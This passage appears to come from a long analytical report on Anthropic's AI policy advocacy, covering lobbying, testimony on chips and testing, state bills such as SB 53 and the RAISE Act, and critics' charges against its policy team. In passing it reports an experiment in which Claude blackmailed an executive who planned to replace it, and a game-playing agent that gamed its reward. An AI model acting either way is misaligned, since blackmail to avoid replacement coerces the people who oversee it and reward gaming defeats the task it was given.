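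Lobbying records show the same addition. Anthropic's 2024 registration listed only AI policy in general. The company's filing for the third quarter of 2025, as Legis1 summarizes it, lists permitting, energy policy for data centers and Trump's executive order on data center permits. It also lists NIST, the CREATE AI Act, export controls and the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Filings list subjects but not the lobbyist's position on them. Legis1 infers that Anthropic was seeking "export flexibility", but in public the company was asking for tighter controls.

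In June 2025 Clark made much the same requests to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. He asked Congress to fund federal tests for such behavior and for national security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute, would run them. He did not ask Congress to make companies take part. He wrote that Anthropic's own agreement with NIST was voluntary and left the company "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models. In 2023 Amodei had suggested that Congress limit that autonomy.

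### State laws and SB 53

Republicans in Congress had meanwhile proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic called it "too blunt an instrument" and repeated its opposition in July in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. Anthropic shared the administration's dislike of a patchwork of state rules and wanted a single national standard. But it objected to stopping the states from acting if the federal government failed to, as it had argued before the election that state laws could serve as a backstop.

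Anthropic described the standard it wanted in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on July 7, 2025. The largest developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of each model's tests, and lying about compliance with the plan would be illegal. Anthropic suggested possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Models would not have to pass any tests. Anthropic called this an interim step and argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

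SB 53, Wiener's next bill, was close to this design, and on September 8 Anthropic (2025) endorsed it while it was still before the legislature. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and risk reports, protect whistleblowers, and pay penalties for breaking their published commitments. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. The company wrote that the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did. Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply, but neither it nor its rivals could later stop publishing if competition tempted them to.

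Anthropic also wanted the law to require more detail about developers' tests than SB 53 did, and to let regulators update the rules, which SB 53 did not. In July 2024 it had been much less willing to trust an agency. It would have let California's officials raise the threshold for covered models, so that the law covered fewer of them, but not lower it.

### Chips

Export controls were Anthropic's most consistent regulatory request, though the request became far more detailed over time. In 2023 Amodei put the supply chain first but didn't propose a particular limit on chip sales. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to control Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market that existing rules did not cover. It also proposed requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Finally,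 it wanted to lower the limit on orders that buyers in many countries could place without review, which was then just under 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $40 million worth.

That summer the administration decided to allow H20 sales to China. Anthropic objected on technical grounds. The H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training, but its memory is fast, and memory speed limits how quickly a finished model can produce text. The newest reasoning models do better when they can produce more text on a problem, so raw computing power understated the chip's usefulness. In his written answers to the committee, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Clark added that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter. One member asked whether Congress should consider licensing open models that raise national security concerns. Clark replied that the government should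 be able to test all models, but did not address licensing.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) asked for more than chip controls. He wanted allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, which is harder than chips to smuggle or stockpile. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad or using American models through foreign subsidiaries. In September Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they were based. Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would place on rivals a burden Anthropic had already accepted.

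Chhabra praised Trump for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China and urged him to withhold the somewhat weaker H200 as well. He said the Biden administration, whose chip export policy he had helped run, had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

### The two periods compared

| Subject | Requests under Biden | Requests under Trump, to the end of 2025 | When the change began |
|---|---|---|---|
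| Testing | 2023: compulsory tests with a pass mark. 2024: developers choose their own tests | Federal testing through voluntary agreements; compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | July 2024 |
| Transparency | Published plans and test results, plus liability or another incentive to make the plans good | Published plans and test results, with penalties for false statements or broken commitments | Emphasis on transparency in July 2024; other incentives dropped after the election |
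| State laws | A backstop if Congress is slow; qualified approval of SB 1047 | No moratorium without a federal standard; endorsement of SB 53 | Little change |
| Export controls | Secure the supply chain | Specific limits on chips, equipment and remote access | Detail added after the election |
| Energy | No request | 50 gigawatts by 2027 and faster permits | After the election |

Anthropic made its energy request after the election, but the election may not have caused it. By Clark's figures, the cost of training a frontier model had risen at least tenfold in about three years, and Anthropic would have needed more electricity under any president. The request was easy to make to Trump because he had already made energy supply a priority.

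### Was transparency a retreat?

Anthropic wanted the law to require less of developers in 2025 than it had in 2023. Under Amodei's 2023 proposal, a developer could not release a model that failed its tests, while under the 2025 framework it would only have to publish a summary of the results. Over the same period, Anthropic came to think the danger was nearer. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the risks it had warned of a year earlier, and in March 2025 it reported that its newest model was better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development.

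Anthropic turned away from prescriptive standards in July 2024, when Biden was president and California Democrats were proposing a stricter law than it would accept, which counts against the idea that it changed its position to suit Trump. Dropping the other incentives is harder to defend. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. The same objection applied to the 2025 framework and to SB 53, which penalizes a company for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones.

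Amodei explained his reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later. He also wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were not enough but had felt like "all that was possible". The first defense implies that strict rules would have been a mistake, and the second that they were politically out of reach. The first fits the SB 1047 letters but not July 2023, when Amodei knew the tests were immature and still asked that models be required to pass them. The second fits 2025 better, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. Clark made a similar point in *Import AI 410* in April 2025, writing that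 politicians use up influence to pass an AI law and get little credit if it works, because most people never learn of the disaster it prevented.

Later events suggest that Anthropic had only postponed its call for binding rules. In August 2024 Amodei thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Less than two years later he called for mandatory third-party tests and a government power to block or reverse a release, comparing this to aircraft regulation. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, states that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". It limits the power to four catastrophic risks and adds safeguards against government misuse, so Clark's worry about the ratchet still had some influence. By then Amodei feared that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic bears a little of the responsibility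 for that delay, because it told legislators in 2024 and 2025 that prescriptive standards would be premature.

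## What officials, reporters and critics say about the team

Outsiders have accused Anthropic's policy team of opposite faults, and nearly everyone in the debate had something to gain or lose. In 2025 a White House adviser blamed the company for a wave of state AI laws, while critics concerned with AI safety accused it of weakening such laws.

### The October 2025 dispute

In October 2025 Clark gave a speech at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he wrote, find "true creatures". He added that some people are spending a great deal of money to convince everyone else that AI is only a tool.

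Clark said he was "deeply afraid" for several reasons. Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of acting as though it knew it was a tool. In 2016, at OpenAI, he and Amodei had written about a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles to hit the same high-scoring barrel instead of finishing the race, setting itself on fire each time. Clark thought a language model trained to be helpful could pursue the wrong goal in much the same way. AI systems were also starting to write parts of the software used to build their successors. He added that these concerns did not depend on whether the systems were conscious.

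His policy request was mild by comparison. He wanted companies to listen to labor groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to "force us" to share data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misbehaving models. Anthropic already supported this transparency policy. But he also expected a crisis, and wrote that it would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". People who suspected Anthropic of using fear to win regulation could cite that line as support.

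David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to Clark on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Sacks meant that Anthropic was scaring governments into passing rules that it could afford to follow and startups could not.

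The claim that Anthropic bears principal responsibility is weak. Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 as written, and Clark publicly criticized New York's AI safety bill after the legislature passed it. Anthropic did back SB 53, and was the only major AI lab to do so, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But that law's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to crushing startups.

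Sacks had his own interests. He is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, as Gizmodo pointed out, and he worked for an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Others who joined in also had interests. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side, runs a competing AI lab, and Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in it. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, had no obvious stake. In *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, she argued that when one big company accepts regulation, the rest of the industry looks selfish. That may explain why Anthropic's stance irritated people so much, though it doesn't show whether the stance was right.

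Clark called the attack "perplexing" and described Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei made the same case at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), without naming Sacks or mentioning Clark's essay. He quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly and listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an energy summit he had attended with Trump, and Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan. He wrote that the company hired from both parties and had opposed only one proposed amendment, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. He also wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

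Most of these facts are easy to check, but Amodei chose them to show agreement. He wrote that the real danger to American leadership was selling chips to China that it could not make itself, and cited two Republican senators who agreed. He did not mention that the administration had decided that summer to allow some of those sales.

Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. According to Nolan, he said that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and that the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026).

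### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

After the vote, Clark objected in a public thread. He thought key definitions were too broad, especially the definition of a safety incident, and that the 72-hour deadline would produce needless reports. He worried that developers might get no chance to fix a deficient plan before the state acted. He also wrote that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, and that "this represents a real risk to smaller companies". Anthropic wanted state bills to cover only transparency and would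 have preferred a single national rule.

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, called parts of the thread misleading. The bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing for the final training runs of frontier models. Courts typically kept the largest fines for severe violations, and financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks. He thought a right to correct violations first would make the law ineffective. He also accused Clark of repeating a falsehood that "an army of lobbyists" was spreading. The AI Alliance, an industry group, had told legislators that the bill would harm startups.

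Both men were arguing about a public text, so their claims are easier to check than most. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) supports Bores on small companies. Its duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on final training runs for such models, an amount few startups come close to spending.

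Some unusual cases slightly support Clark. A cheaper model could count toward the total if its developer trained it on a frontier model's outputs and spent more than $5 million on computing. A company that bought full rights to a frontier model would also take on the seller's duties, whatever its size. A startup with rich investors and almost no revenue might also qualify. But Clark did not say he meant companies like these, and most readers would have pictured much smaller ones.

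His other criticisms were better supported. The bill gave developers no time to correct a violation. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, though the amount had to reflect the severity. Reportable incidents included a model acting without a user's request, but only if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. A developer might have struggled to judge that in three days.

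Bores was defending a bill he had drafted, and Clark's employer, Anthropic, would have had to obey it. Bores consulted Anthropic and OpenAI while drafting the bill and removed some provisions after those talks, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Anthropic therefore had a chance to influence the bill before Clark criticized it.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the wording of SB 53. Legislators won back some stricter terms, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and Hochul signed the bill on December 19. Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a 2026 bill that replaces the original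 text, contains the agreed changes.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Over $100 million spent on final training runs | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
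| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendments met several of Clark's objections. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident now involve actual harm, and smaller developers of frontier models have only lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported the signed version and called for a federal law, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. City & State did not report what Anthropic asked Hochul for, so Anthropic's influence on the final text is unclear. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

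### Samin's allegations

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin published a long post arguing that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy. He hoped that employees would push for stronger governance or consider stopping work on more capable models. He alleged that Anthropic had privately opposed binding rules in Europe, tried to kill SB 1047, and sought federal preemption. He does not claim to have attended the meetings he describes. He withheld most of his sources' names to protect them, and wrote that he had seen supporting documents in some cases.

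The European allegation comes from unnamed policymakers and nonprofit staff, who told Samin that Anthropic's representatives had opposed making safety policies like its own compulsory, using the same talking points as OpenAI's. Some of these people may have attended the meetings, but Samin gives no dates or notes for them. In 2024 Anthropic publicly accepted a legal duty to have a safety plan but did not want officials to decide what went in it. The representatives' exact words matter because opposing any such duty in Brussels would have contradicted that position, whereas objecting only to official control of the plan's contents would have been consistent with it.

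Samin also reported that in May 2025 someone warned members of Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust about a plan to work with rivals to weaken or kill the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI. Even if this report is accurate, the warning doesn't prove that the plan existed.

Public documents support part of Samin's case on SB 1047. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for a weaker bill. Samin inferred that the company also wanted to kill the bill, because its proposed amendments covered subjects handled by many committees, and each committee would get another chance to block it. Max Tegmark, a prominent AI safety campaigner, called this "a cynical procedural move". Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. Amendments that broad could have endangered the bill even if Anthropic wanted it to pass, so they are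 poor evidence of motive.

Samin overstated some of what the letters show. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to remove the whistleblower protections, when it had asked to narrow them. He also disputed Anthropic's description of the final bill as halfway to what it wanted, counting five requests fully met, three partly met and one refused. That count gives a reporting deadline the same weight as the state's power to sue before any harm. Anthropic's main concern was that power, and part of it remained in the final bill. Samin was right that the company never formally supported the amended bill. His claim that only pressure from staff softened its position depends on unnamed sources.

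The preemption claim has the least support. Samin wrote that in December 2024 Clark tried to push Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, toward federal preemption, but cited no public evidence. One reader replied that nobody could evaluate this without knowing what Obernolte already thought, since Clark might have been responding to the congressman's own plans. The reader added that it also mattered which state laws would be overridden and what would replace them. Samin's one sentence on the subject did not specify whether Clark asked for a federal standard that could override state laws, which was already Anthropic's public position that October, or asked Congress to block state laws without a federal standard, which Anthropic publicly opposed six months later.

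Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Samin's method more generally. He thought the post mixed evidence with inference and did not consider whether Anthropic's leaders had simply changed their minds. He suggested reading it as a collection of links and ignoring most of the story around them. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, though this gives him no obvious reason to defend Anthropic, a rival. Samin replied that he wanted people to point out specific errors, and he did correct some. He removed a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee after a reader pointed out that it was another person's recollection of a conversation.

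Anthropic does not seem to have answered officially. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on its alignment research, replied in his own name that he had private information pointing "in very different directions", and that some of Samin's sources had lied about the company before. He published no evidence for either statement. He apparently also wrote a further reply, which rated three claims "complicated, false, and false": that Anthropic weakened SB 1047, that it tried to kill the bill, and that it behaved better only under internal pressure. The reply argued that Anthropic had wanted to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could, but Newsom vetoed the weaker bill.

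A public recording supports a milder version of the critics' complaint. At a Washington forum in May 2024, Senator Cory Booker asked Clark an open-ended question about policy. Clark wanted tests for national security misuse, but thought the country could otherwise "mostly rely on existing regulations", and he called America's failure to use AI the greatest risk. He did not mention losing control of AI systems, the main fear in his essay 17 months later. He may have changed his mind or tailored his answer to the audience.

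### How both charges could be partly true

Sacks compared Anthropic's preferred policy with having no state AI laws, while Samin compared it with the strictest bills proposed, so a company that wants light regulation will seem too eager for regulation to Sacks and too timid to Samin. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, which made some regulation more likely. But it also asked California to weaken SB 1047 and criticized the RAISE Act, which both went further than the transparency rules it preferred.

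Samin's complaint is closer to the usual meaning of regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that suit them. SB 53 required little that Anthropic was not already doing, but the same was true of several rivals, so Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence of a plan to shut out competitors.

Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, after leaving his government post, and warned that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues for model approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, also reports Amodei's answer that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. Kahn accepted that big companies find rules easier to follow, but noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The worry about queues had some basis, because by then Anthropic was asking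 for mandatory tests before release. When Sacks first made the charge, in October 2025, the company was mainly asking developers to publish their safety plans and test results, which doesn't involve waiting for approval.
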